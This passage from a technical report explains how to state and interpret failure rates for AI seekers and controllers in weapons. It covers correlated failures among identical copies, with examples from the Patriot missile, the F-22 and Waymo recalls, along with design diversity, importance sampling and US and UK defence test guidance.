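When seekers share a scene, a launch is more likely to have no failures, so a force that uses its seekers this way may go a long time without seeing one. Sharing a scene also makes the worst case far more likely. The per-trial failure rate is 0.004 in every row, so a commander can't use it to work out which row applies.

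Shared failures also make redundancy less useful. If two seekers each failed once in 250 attempts, independently of each other, both would miss a target about once in 62,500 attempts. But two copies fired at the same truck meet the same scene, so they both fail once in 250. The second missile still helps if the first has a cracked solder joint, but not if the scene causes the failure. *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience* (Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues, 2006) describes the same problem in nuclear plants. Many safety systems there have several redundant channels, but if the channels run the same software, a software failure disables all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

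Copies in a real fleet never receive exactly the same pixels, so the fleet's actual result falls between the first and last rows of the table. Testers can estimate where it falls from how often repeated runs of the same scene give different results, as described earlier.

### One unknown rate for the whole fleet

A failure in one copy is also evidence about the others, even when the copies see separate scenes. The table leaves this out because it assumes a known failure rate of 0.004. A real assessor doesn't know the rate, but does know that all the copies have the same one if they draw scenes from the same distribution.

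An assessor who starts with a uniform prior and sees $n$ trials without a failure gives the next trial a $1/(n+2)$ chance of failing, as explained earlier. Suppose that trial does fail. The assessor's belief in each rate $p$ is now proportional to $p(1-p)^n$, and the probability that a second copy fails on a separate scene is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^2(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{2}{n+3}$$

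After 748 clean trials, the first failure almost doubles the assessor's probability of failure, from 1 in 750 to 2 in 751. The first copy's failure is evidence that the rate is probably higher than the assessor thought, but it has no physical effect on the second copy.

The doubling comes from the uniform prior. The earlier assessor who had worked on similar seekers would raise the probability only from 0.0057 to 0.0063. Someone who had already seen 40 failures in 10,000 trials would hardly change their estimate. The first failure matters most in a fleet with a perfect record, because that record leaves the most doubt about how low the rate is. It also matters more if someone can tell what went wrong. If the seeker mistook a snowy bus for a truck, the assessor should become much more worried about copies flying over snow but only slightly more worried about copies in the desert.

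Structural engineers have a general account of this effect. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. They warn that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent, and that an engineer who misclassifies it may overlook the dependence. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind, which is random but has long-term statistics that engineers estimate from past records and could estimate better with more. If the estimate is too low, every building designed from it is too weak. For the seekers, uncertainty about which scene comes next is aleatory, and uncertainty about their common failure rate is epistemic.

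The effect is small for 50 trials but large for thousands. Suppose a fleet that passed 748 tests without a failure encounters 5,000 separate scenes. With the uniform prior, the expected number of failures is 5,000/750, or about 7. An analyst who treated 1/750 as the known rate would put the chance of more than 20 failures below 1 in 100,000. An analyst who accounted for uncertainty about the rate, which all the copies share, would put it at about 5%.

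### A million copies for an hour

Low failure rates take so long to demonstrate that testers may want to run many copies at once. A test that would take 34,000 years with one unit would take about three and a half years with 10,000.

Daniels and Tudor object to adding up hours across copies, which treats a million copies running for an hour each as equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. They argue that a million one-hour runs give no confidence that the software will run for two hours, let alone for months. Ladkin compares trials instead of hours. He says that one copy completing a million trials and a million copies completing one trial each seem to define the same Bernoulli process, or very nearly the same, and that Daniels and Tudor give no argument to the contrary.

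On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. The computer counted tenths of a second as a whole number, then converted the count to seconds using 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion introduced a small error that grew with the count. After the radar spotted a missile, the system used the converted time to calculate the area to search next, called the range gate.

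| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the radar was searching in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Its designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one location. A restart took about a minute and would have reset the clock to zero.

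If the army had run a million Patriot computers for an hour each, none would have drifted more than 7 metres, and the $3/p$ rule would have supported a failure rate below 3 in a million hours. But a single computer left running would have become useless within a day. Daniels and Tudor are therefore right about hours of continuous operation. Ladkin's reply replaces hours with trials, which changes their example. The Poisson process he suggests for continuous operation has the same problem if its failure rate is constant, because it also adds up hours from different copies. To avoid this, the rate would have to vary with the time since the last restart.

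Ladkin is right about trials that meet his conditions. If each trial is a complete flight from a fresh start, and the scenes come independently from the same distribution, it makes no difference which copy flies. For a frozen classifier without memory, the time since it was switched on has no effect.

Both sides overlook when and where a fleet's copies run. A million copies running during the same hour share a date and season, so they can all miss winter and leap day. One copy operating for a million hours, or 114 years, runs through every season but perhaps in only one place. Testers who pool results from a fleet need them to cover different times and places, and to come from the same software version. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) cites more than 100 million miles of driving by its robotaxis, but the company updates their software regularly, so those miles don't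 all describe the current version.

### Twelve fighters and the date line

Every copy of the Patriot software had the flaw, but GAO describes only one battery failing because of it. In February 2007, a flaw appears to have affected several aircraft on one flight. FlightGlobal reported that 12 F-22s had to turn back on their way from Hawaii to Japan, on the fighter's first overseas deployment. Johnson (2007), writing for the US Air Force in *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, mentions only a software issue affecting navigation.

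According to Time, the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code contained no instructions for crossing the International Date Line. Don Shepperd, a retired general, said in a television interview that appears in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* that the aircraft lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) reports that the pilots tried to reboot without success, and that neither the Air Force nor the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had explained the cause. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force declined to give details. The date line is therefore a plausible explanation but not an official one, and it is unclear from the public accounts exactly how many of the 12 aircraft lost their systems.

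If the explanation is right, having 12 aircraft gave no protection, because they all ran the same software and crossed the same line. They got home by following their refuelling tankers, which were a different type of aircraft.

Neither military case involved a learned component. Both flaws were in ordinary code.

### Robotaxi fleets

Robotaxis offer better evidence about learned systems because they are numerous, run the same software and operate in public. Waymo, the largest American operator, uses neural networks to interpret sensor data and predict how other road users will move.

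On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit it too. Nobody was hurt. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move. Waymo reported that all 444 recalled vehicles had the defect.

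This is close to the last row of the table. Waymo considered such a tow exceptionally rare, so two independent failures within minutes would have been a remarkable coincidence. But both vehicles ran identical software and encountered the same pickup, which explains the second collision without a coincidence. A learned predictor may have caused it, but the form doesn't name a component, and its cause field is blank.

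Waymo's cars later failed repeatedly at roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five cases on 19 April 2026 in which Waymos drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo again reported the defect in 100% of the recalled vehicles, this time 3,871. It said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone (which would suggest a perception error) or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards (which would suggest a planning error). The report doesn't specify whether the seven cars met the same closure or how many Waymos handled closures correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate or a correlation from it.

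Waymo updated every car by 29 June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California then banned the whole fleet from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state cited two recent incidents, including one in which three Waymos entered the same construction closure. The ban is reasonable for identical copies because a few failures are evidence about every car, whereas regulators would hardly ban all human drivers over three drivers' mistakes.

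Other recalls covered behaviour common to a whole fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped for a school bus but moved off before it had finished signalling. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymos that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not always stop.

Copies can also fail together because they depend on the same people or equipment. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo says that its cars successfully treated more than 7,000 dark signals as four-way stops. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Some cars added to the traffic jams while they waited for a response, and Waymo paused its service. The driving software may have made no mistakes in the usual sense,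 and the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, when fewer cars needed help at once. A military that relies on a few operators to supervise many weapons could face the same problem, because most of the requests for help caused by a confusing scene would arrive together.

A central fault may also explain the largest of these incidents. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating, and Gioino (2026) wrote that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. A hundred cars all over a city are unlikely to have simultaneously encountered scenes that their classifiers get wrong, so a server or network failure seems more likely.

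Similar records for learned components in weapons are scarce. In May 2026 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives proposed that the Department of Defense collect reports of AI incidents. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitored such incidents at the time.

### Whether different software helps

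The F-22s could follow the tankers home because the tankers did not share their fault. If copies fail together because they are identical, a designer could use different versions instead, in the hope that when one fails, another works.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with student programs for the imaginary missile interceptor described earlier. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, without working together, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. The versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. More than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

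Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never meet still tend to fail on the same ones. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. One version fails on a random input with probability $E[\theta]$, the average of $\theta(x)$ over the input distribution. Two versions written independently both fail with probability

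$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

For example, suppose many teams each train a classifier for the seeker. Ten of the 1,000 scene types are hard, and 40% of the classifiers fail on each of them. None fail on the other 990. An average classifier then has a failure rate of $0.01\times0.4=0.004$, as before. Two classifiers from different teams both fail with probability $0.01\times0.4^2=0.0016$. This is lower than the 0.004 for two identical copies, but 100 times higher than the 0.000016 expected if their failures were independent.

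Les Hatton used the Knight and Leveson data to estimate the benefit of running three versions and taking a majority vote. Daniels and Tudor quote his result, a five- to ninefold improvement over a single version. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. Daniels and Tudor want more experiments before anyone relies on the method, and they point out that it can't help when the requirements are wrong, since every team works from the same ones. Shared training data can cause much the same problem for learned components. If two teams buy images from the same supplier and none of the images show buses in snow, both classifiers may fail to recognize them.

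Measurements on neural networks support this. Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared image classifiers picture by picture in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) and found that networks with quite different designs made errors on many of the same images. The networks' errors overlapped with people's little more than expected by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models' errors were highly correlated even across companies.

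The 60% figure matters for a system that compares two models' answers and stops if they differ, because such a system catches an error only when the models disagree. The figure does not measure how often both models are wrong, which is what matters when one correct model is enough for the mission to succeed. Both studies used ordinary test images or questions, so a weapons designer would have to measure the overlap again on military scenes.

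Designers can make joint failures rarer by using versions that tend to fail on different inputs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if two development methods tend to produce errors on different inputs, their versions can fail together even less often than independent ones would. A second camera classifier will probably fail in the same snow as the first, but a radar may not. Geirhos's result suggests that a person checking the image could also catch many of a network's errors, if there is time.

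### Scharre's argument about fleets of weapons

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre applied the problem of identical copies to autonomous weapons. He argues that people differ, so one soldier may correctly judge a situation that another misjudges, whereas copies of an autonomous weapon would all make the same mistake in the same situation. A single malfunctioning weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and if other weapons of its type had the same flaw, large numbers could do so at once. He measures the danger by the harm the weapons could do before a person regained control.

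Supporters of autonomous weapons often reply that machines could make fewer mistakes than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, has argued that they might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Arkin and Scharre could both be right, because Arkin's claim is about the average number of errors and Scharre's is about the worst case. If 50 soldiers each had a 1% chance of error, independently of one another, they would make 0.5 errors on average, compared with 0.2 for the 50 seekers. But the chance of all 50 soldiers being wrong would be 1 in $10^{100}$, compared with 1 in 250 for seekers facing the same scene. Robotaxis show the same contrast. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, yet California took the whole fleet off its freeways.

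Soldiers' errors aren't fully independent either. Soldiers share training, orders and intelligence reports, so a unit told that a bus is carrying enemy fighters may fire on it together. The contrast with identical copies is therefore less extreme than in the calculation, but each soldier still has some chance of noticing the children on board.

Another reply is that developers can correct every copy at once, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the company began installing a fix for the towed-truck error nine days after the collisions and finished about three weeks later. This is a real advantage in peacetime but less useful in a war. Two weeks before the Dhahran attack, the US Army had data from Israel showing the Patriot's drift. It released corrected software on 16 February, but the software reached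 Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. An enemy who finds a scene that defeats one seeker can also use it against every copy until the correction arrives.

A force can limit the damage without new software by launching copies a few at a time and stopping after the first failure. If the 50 seekers met a bad scene one after another, and someone noticed the first mistake immediately, the operator could keep the other 49 from repeating it. But the operator needs a quick way to recognise a failure and a way to stop the remaining copies. In Phoenix, several minutes passed between the two collisions, and the second car still hit the pickup.

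## What a per-trial failure rate can mean for a weapons classifier or controller

A commander deciding whether to launch 50 seekers at once may know only that the classifier "fails in 0.4% of trials." That figure could be a score on a test set, a long-run frequency, a degree of belief about the next engagement or a forecast for the whole salvo. Each meaning depends on different facts and supports different decisions.

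### Four readings of 0.4%

Suppose testers show the classifier 2,000 labelled scenes and it gets 8 wrong. As a test score, the 0.4% failure rate describes only those scenes, and it is correct if the labels and the count are correct. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational tests of AI-enabled systems, similarly defines accuracy as the percentage of correct outputs "over a specific dataset". Testers can use such a score to rank two versions tested on the same scenes. It can also be a basis for accepting or rejecting a product if the contract names the dataset and the pass mark and the scenes resemble the intended use.

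Reading the rate as a long-run frequency also requires that the scenes in use come from the same source as the test scenes and that the classifier stay the same. Even then, 8 failures in 2,000 random scenes are consistent with a true rate from about 0.17% to 0.79%. This is the reading to use for planning munitions. If the rate is 0.4% and a campaign involves 2,000 engagements with separate scenes, the planner should expect 8 failures, with a 97% chance of no more than 13. To cover 13 failures, the planner needs 13 spare weapons that find their targets in some other way, because copies of the seeker would fail on the same scenes.

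To authorise a single strike, a commander needs a degree of belief that the seeker will fail on that strike. The figure of 0.4% is right only if the commander knows nothing that distinguishes this scene from the average one. Suppose that 50 of the seeker's 1,000 scene types include snow, and that all 4 bad types are among them. A commander who knows this should put the chance of failure at 4 in 50, or 8%, if there is snow, and at zero if there isn't. A commander who doesn't know about the problem with snow can still reasonably say 0.4%.

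The share of seekers that fail in a salvo of 50 cannot be 0.4%, because a single failure is 2%. The share will be close to 0.4% only if thousands of seekers meet separate scenes. To judge the worst case, the commander needs to know how many seekers will share a scene and whether having all of them fail together would be tolerable.

### When a failing scene is known

Suppose testers discover that one of the bad types is a snow-covered bus beside a barn. The seeker fails every time on that type, so the average failure rate of 0.4% doesn't help a commander who is about to attack near such a barn. The right response is to repair the flaw or stop using the seeker there.

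How many uses a restriction rules out depends on what the crew can recognise before launch. If they can recognise this exact type of scene, avoiding it rules out 0.1% of uses and removes a quarter of the failures. If they can only tell whether there is snow, they have to give up 5% of uses to remove all the failures, even though the seeker would have worked in 46 of the 50 types of scene ruled out. Avoiding snow is worthwhile if a failure means hitting a bus, but perhaps not if it means wasting a missile.

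Armed forces already restrict equipment in similar ways. According to the U.S. Army's *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, the Army's test command historically wrote safety releases for one unit at one location, with a set expiration date. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends certifying an autonomous system task by task, much as the military qualifies human operators, and withholding certification for tasks where it has not proved trustworthy.

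Restrictions on how a weapon is used can loosen once it is in service. The same guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. If crews did the same with a weapon whose frozen classifier had been tested only on parked trucks, they would have no measured failure rate for moving ones.

### How finely to divide a rate

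A commander who sees snow wants the failure rate in snow or, better still, the rate in snow at dusk, at long range and over farmland. Each extra condition makes the figure more relevant but leaves fewer trials to support it. Suppose a classifier completes 3,000 independent trials, spread evenly over all the conditions, without a failure.

| Conditions reported separately | Combinations | Trials in each | 95% upper bound on the failure rate in each |
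|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 kinds of weather | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Weather and 4 kinds of terrain | 12 | 250 | 1.2% |
| Weather, terrain and 4 times of day | 48 | about 62 | 4.7% |
| All of these and 5 ranges | 240 | about 12 | 21% |

A bound of 21% is useless for authorising a strike. Lowering the bound to 0.1% for all 240 combinations would take about 720,000 trials. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so up to 12 of the 240 could be wrong on average. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems estimates that the conditions and scenarios such a system may encounter could easily number in the billions or trillions, so most combinations will never be tested.

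A separate failure rate for a condition such as snow is worth having if the crew can observe the condition before launch and would act differently because of it. The exact angle of the sun on the target may affect the classifier just as much, but if nobody can predict it, a rate for each angle can't change a decision.

When a condition has few trials, statisticians often pull its estimated failure rate towards the overall rate. Suppose 12 trials in snow at dusk include one failure, or 8.3%, while the overall rate is 0.4%. An assessor who gives the overall rate the weight of 100 trials would estimate $(0.4+1)/(100+12)$, or about 1.3%. This works well if failure rates differ little between conditions, but a classifier's failures may be concentrated in one condition, and the averaging then hides that condition's high failure rate, which is the most important result.

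The tester does better to treat the failure as a reason to test more scenes in snow at dusk. If the true rate there is 8%, another 36 scenes will produce at least one more failure about 95% of the time. The tester then has to weight the results by condition before recalculating the overall rate.

### Missed targets and mistaken targets

A seeker can fail to recognise its target, which wastes a missile and may leave a threat in place, or it can mistake something else for its target, which may kill the people on a bus. A single error rate combines the two. If a classifier examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are missile launchers, and gets 40 objects wrong, its error rate is 0.4% whether it missed 40 launchers or mistook 40 other objects for launchers.

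| | All 40 errors are missed launchers | All 40 errors are other objects labelled "launcher" |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Launchers found | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Other objects labelled "launcher" | 0 | 40 |
| Share of "launcher" labels that are correct | 100% | 71% |

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999% accurate but useless. It also describes recall, the share of real targets that the classifier finds, and precision, the share of its "target" labels that are correct. The F1 score combines the two into one number but weights them equally, which the guidebook says is wrong for most real missions.

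Precision also depends on what else is in the area. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), a paper from two US Navy institutions, argues that 90% success is not good enough for a classifier that must tell a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. That is right, but the paper then treats the remaining 10% as the likelihood of choosing a church or hospital, which doesn't follow.

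Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 10% of towers for launchers. In a desert with one launcher and no towers, it may miss the launcher, but there are no towers to mislabel. In towns with one launcher and 20 towers each, it will label an average of two towers per town as launchers, and only about 31% of its "launcher" labels will be correct.

Even a low rate of mistaken identity per object can be dangerous if a seeker examines many objects. At 0.1% per object, a seeker that examines 500 independent objects during a flight has a 39% chance of at least one mistake. A commander therefore needs the rate per flight over a stated kind of area. Designers can lower this rate by requiring a higher score before the classifier labels something a target, but the seeker will then miss more real targets.

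### Failure rates for controllers

A controller's output changes its next input. If it turns a missile's fin too far, the next sensor reading comes from a different position. A trial therefore has to be a whole trajectory, from a specified starting state until the missile hits something, misses or aborts.

A frozen controller adds no randomness of its own. The chance comes from the starting conditions, such as the missile's speed and position at launch, from disturbances such as gusts of wind, and from sensor noise. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a NASA presentation, define failure probability on this basis. With the starting state written out, their definition becomes

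$$\mu=\mathrm{E}\left[f(s_0,x_0,\dots,x_{T-1})\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $x_t$ is the random disturbance at step $t$, including sensor noise, and $T$ is the number of steps. The function $f$ equals 1 if the trajectory reaches a failure state and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over all starting states and disturbances, weighted by their probabilities. The formula is the same as the one for a classifier's failure rate, except that each trial is a whole flight instead of a single image.

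Suppose a missile follows a line to its target. It can be near the line, far from it, or so far away that it loses the target. At each of three steps, a sensor reports which side of the line the missile is on, and the controller steers accordingly. Each report has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. After a correct report the missile is near the line, and after a wrong one it moves one stage further away.

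A missile that starts near the line loses its target if two wrong reports come in a row. Either the first two are wrong, with probability 0.01, or the first is right and the next two are wrong, with probability $0.9\times0.01=0.009$. The failure rate is therefore 1.9%. A missile that starts far from the line also fails if the first report is wrong, so its rate is $0.1+0.009$, or 10.9%. If 80% of launches start near the line, the overall rate is

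$$0.8\times0.019+0.2\times0.109=0.037$$

If rough weather means that only half of launches start near the line, the same controller has a failure rate of 6.4%.

The controller in this example always gives the right command for the report it receives. A tester who replayed recorded reports and checked each command would find no errors. The failures appear only in a test where each command affects the missile's next position. A talk announced for JuliaCon 2025, a programming conference, has a similar case, in which observation errors mislead a controller meant to keep two aircraft from colliding.

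The result is also sensitive to the assumed noise. If each report has a 20% chance of being wrong instead of 10%, the failure rate from a near start rises from 1.9% to 7.2%. If the chance stays at 10% but the three reports in a flight are always either all correct or all wrong, the failure rate rises to 10%.

The simplest way to estimate $\mu$ is to simulate many random flights and count the failures, but Lipkis and Agogino point out that this is inefficient when failures are rare. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% takes about 10 million simulated flights. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. At most speeds and distances nothing happens, but near the limit of safe operation a sudden stop by the car in front causes a collision. Almost all random tests may fall among the safe cases.

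Importance sampling reduces this waste by making disturbances more common in the simulation than in reality, then correcting for the difference. Suppose the tester makes each report to the missile wrong half the time. From a near start, 37.5% of simulated flights then fail. Any particular sequence with two wrong reports occurs in 12.5% of simulated flights but only 0.9% of real ones, so each failure with that sequence counts as $0.9/12.5=0.072$ of a failure. A failure with three wrong reports counts as 0.008. The weighted average is still 1.9%, but the tester needs far fewer simulated flights to estimate it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) develops a version in which the choice of disturbances depends on the system's current state.

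Falsification, described earlier, searches for failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) also treats falsification and failure probability estimation as separate techniques. According to the 2024 paper on importance sampling, falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe.

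The failure criterion also needs care, because a flight can be dangerous even if every part works as designed. Mutuel's US Army briefing, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, lists four ways a control action can cause a hazard. The controller may not take the action, take it when it is unsafe, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it too long or stop it too soon. A simulation will count flights with these hazards as successes unless its failure criterion includes them.

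The guidebook on autonomous systems describes a team that used this method before flight-testing an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through the required safety processes, the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. For example, the procedures for handing control between the human and the aircraft were sometimes ambiguous.

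### What defence guidance asks for

Under the US testing guidance in Manual 5000.101, a programme's test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but each programme sets its own required values. Developers may repeat training until the model reaches those values. Testers then evaluate it on independent data that the developers have not seen. The data must represent operational use, but they also include examples unlike the training data, to show whether the model copes with change. This mixture helps testers find weaknesses, but they would have to weight the results to estimate the failure rate in use.

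The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Developers often train controllers this way. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers the method briefly and calls the reward function the natural measure of performance. But an average reward can hide dangerous behaviour. Suppose a controller scores 1 point for hitting its target, 0 for hitting nothing, and −10 for hitting anything else. A controller that hits its target in 95% of flights and nothing in the rest averages 0.95 points. One that hits its target in 99.6% of flights and something else in 0.4% averages slightly more, at 0.956 points.

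The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends tracking major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, and using the trend to predict when a system will be good enough. It sets no target and notes that most models for such predictions don't account for changes in the environment.

Safety reviews rely even less on rates. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires rigorous verification and realistic testing but gives no number. Mutuel's briefing proposes analysing hazards in the context of an operation and doesn't require a failure rate.

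*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) comes closer by tying a rate to its inputs, though only in documentation. The US Navy's weapon safety organisation funded the research, which uses the MIL-STD-882E control categories described earlier. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing all the required safety tasks would probably be impossible for a learned function that could cause a catastrophe, so they recommend reducing its autonomy. If designers can't add a person or a conventional safeguard, they recommend documenting the function's weaknesses, including its expected success rate and how well the data samples represent the wider population.

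The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires military AI to align with five principles, including reliability. A published summary of the directive mentions guidance on safety and assurance but no failure rate.

It makes sense for each programme to set its own limit, because a tolerable failure rate for a decoy may be intolerable for a missile. But requiring programmes to state the source of the inputs behind every failure rate they report would take little effort and would prevent many misunderstandings. US guidance is still developing. In January, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon AI office's web page on AI assurance was blank apart from the words "coming soon".

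### What happens to a rate after retraining

As noted earlier, test results for one version of a classifier don't automatically apply after retraining. But the failure rate can change only through inputs to which the two versions give different labels, so

$$|p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}|\le \Pr\left(f_{\text{new}}(x)\neq f_{\text{old}}(x)\right)$$

Testers don't need correct labels to estimate how often two versions of a classifier disagree. They can run both versions on the same images from the place of use. If the versions agree on 30,000 independent scenes, the testers can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1 scene in 10,000, and therefore that their failure rates differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. If the versions disagree on 300 of the scenes, a person needs to label only those 300 to find out which version makes fewer errors on the whole set.

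A slightly better test score is weak evidence of improvement. Suppose the old version gets 8 of 2,000 scenes wrong and the new one gets 6 wrong, because retraining fixed 5 errors and introduced 3. If the two versions were equally good, at least 5 of the 8 changes would be improvements about 36% of the time. The 3 new errors deserve more attention than the drop in the error rate, because the new version is now known to fail on those scenes.

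Test plans under Manual 5000.101 must state when, how and how often developers train a model, including during test events, and identify the retesting this requires. The manual also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on different hardware. Even without retraining, the resulting model may give different outputs, so it needs its own failure rate.

The U.S. Army's *The Safe Advantage* lists questions for a safety engineer to answer about each planned software release, such as whether the changes introduce new hazards or new causes of hazards. For a retrained network, the engineer has to answer these questions mainly by testing it.

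It is even harder to assign a failure rate to a system that keeps learning in service, because test results give only a snapshot of it, as the guidebook on autonomous systems points out. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may affect how it handles other brown terrain. If such a vehicle learns something after each of 748 trials, its record covers 748 versions with one trial each. Testers can avoid this by restoring the same weights before every mission and counting any learning during the mission as part of the trial. The resulting rate applies in service only if the vehicle is also reset to those weights before each mission.

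### What a usable statement must contain

People can use a failure rate safely only if they know what it covers. The table lists the minimum they need to know, using the example of a hypothetical seeker that missed its target in 12 of 3,000 simulated flights.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Build 4.2, including the weights, the score required for a "target" label and the camera model | Changing any of these can change the rate |
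| Trial | One flight, from launch to impact or abort | A rate per image can't replace a rate per flight |
| Starting state | Fresh restart, 8 km from the target, no stored tracks | Memory and launch position affect what happens next |
| Input source | Random draws from missions planned for one region between April and October | Other places and seasons may have more bad scenes |
| Failure criterion | The target is present and the seeker does not select it | Misses and mistaken targets need separate rates |
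| Distinct scenarios | 3,000, each flown once | Repeats of one scenario add little evidence |
| Dependence assumption | Scenes are independent of one another | Correlated scenes reduce the effective number of trials |
| Copies covered | Any number of copies of build 4.2, if each meets a separate scene | Copies that share a scene may all fail together |

These results give a miss rate of 0.4%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.65%. If none of the 3,000 flights selected a wrong target, a tester can also put the rate of mistaken targets below 0.1% per flight, subject to the same conditions. Neither figure applies to a strike in November or to ten seekers launched at the same truck.
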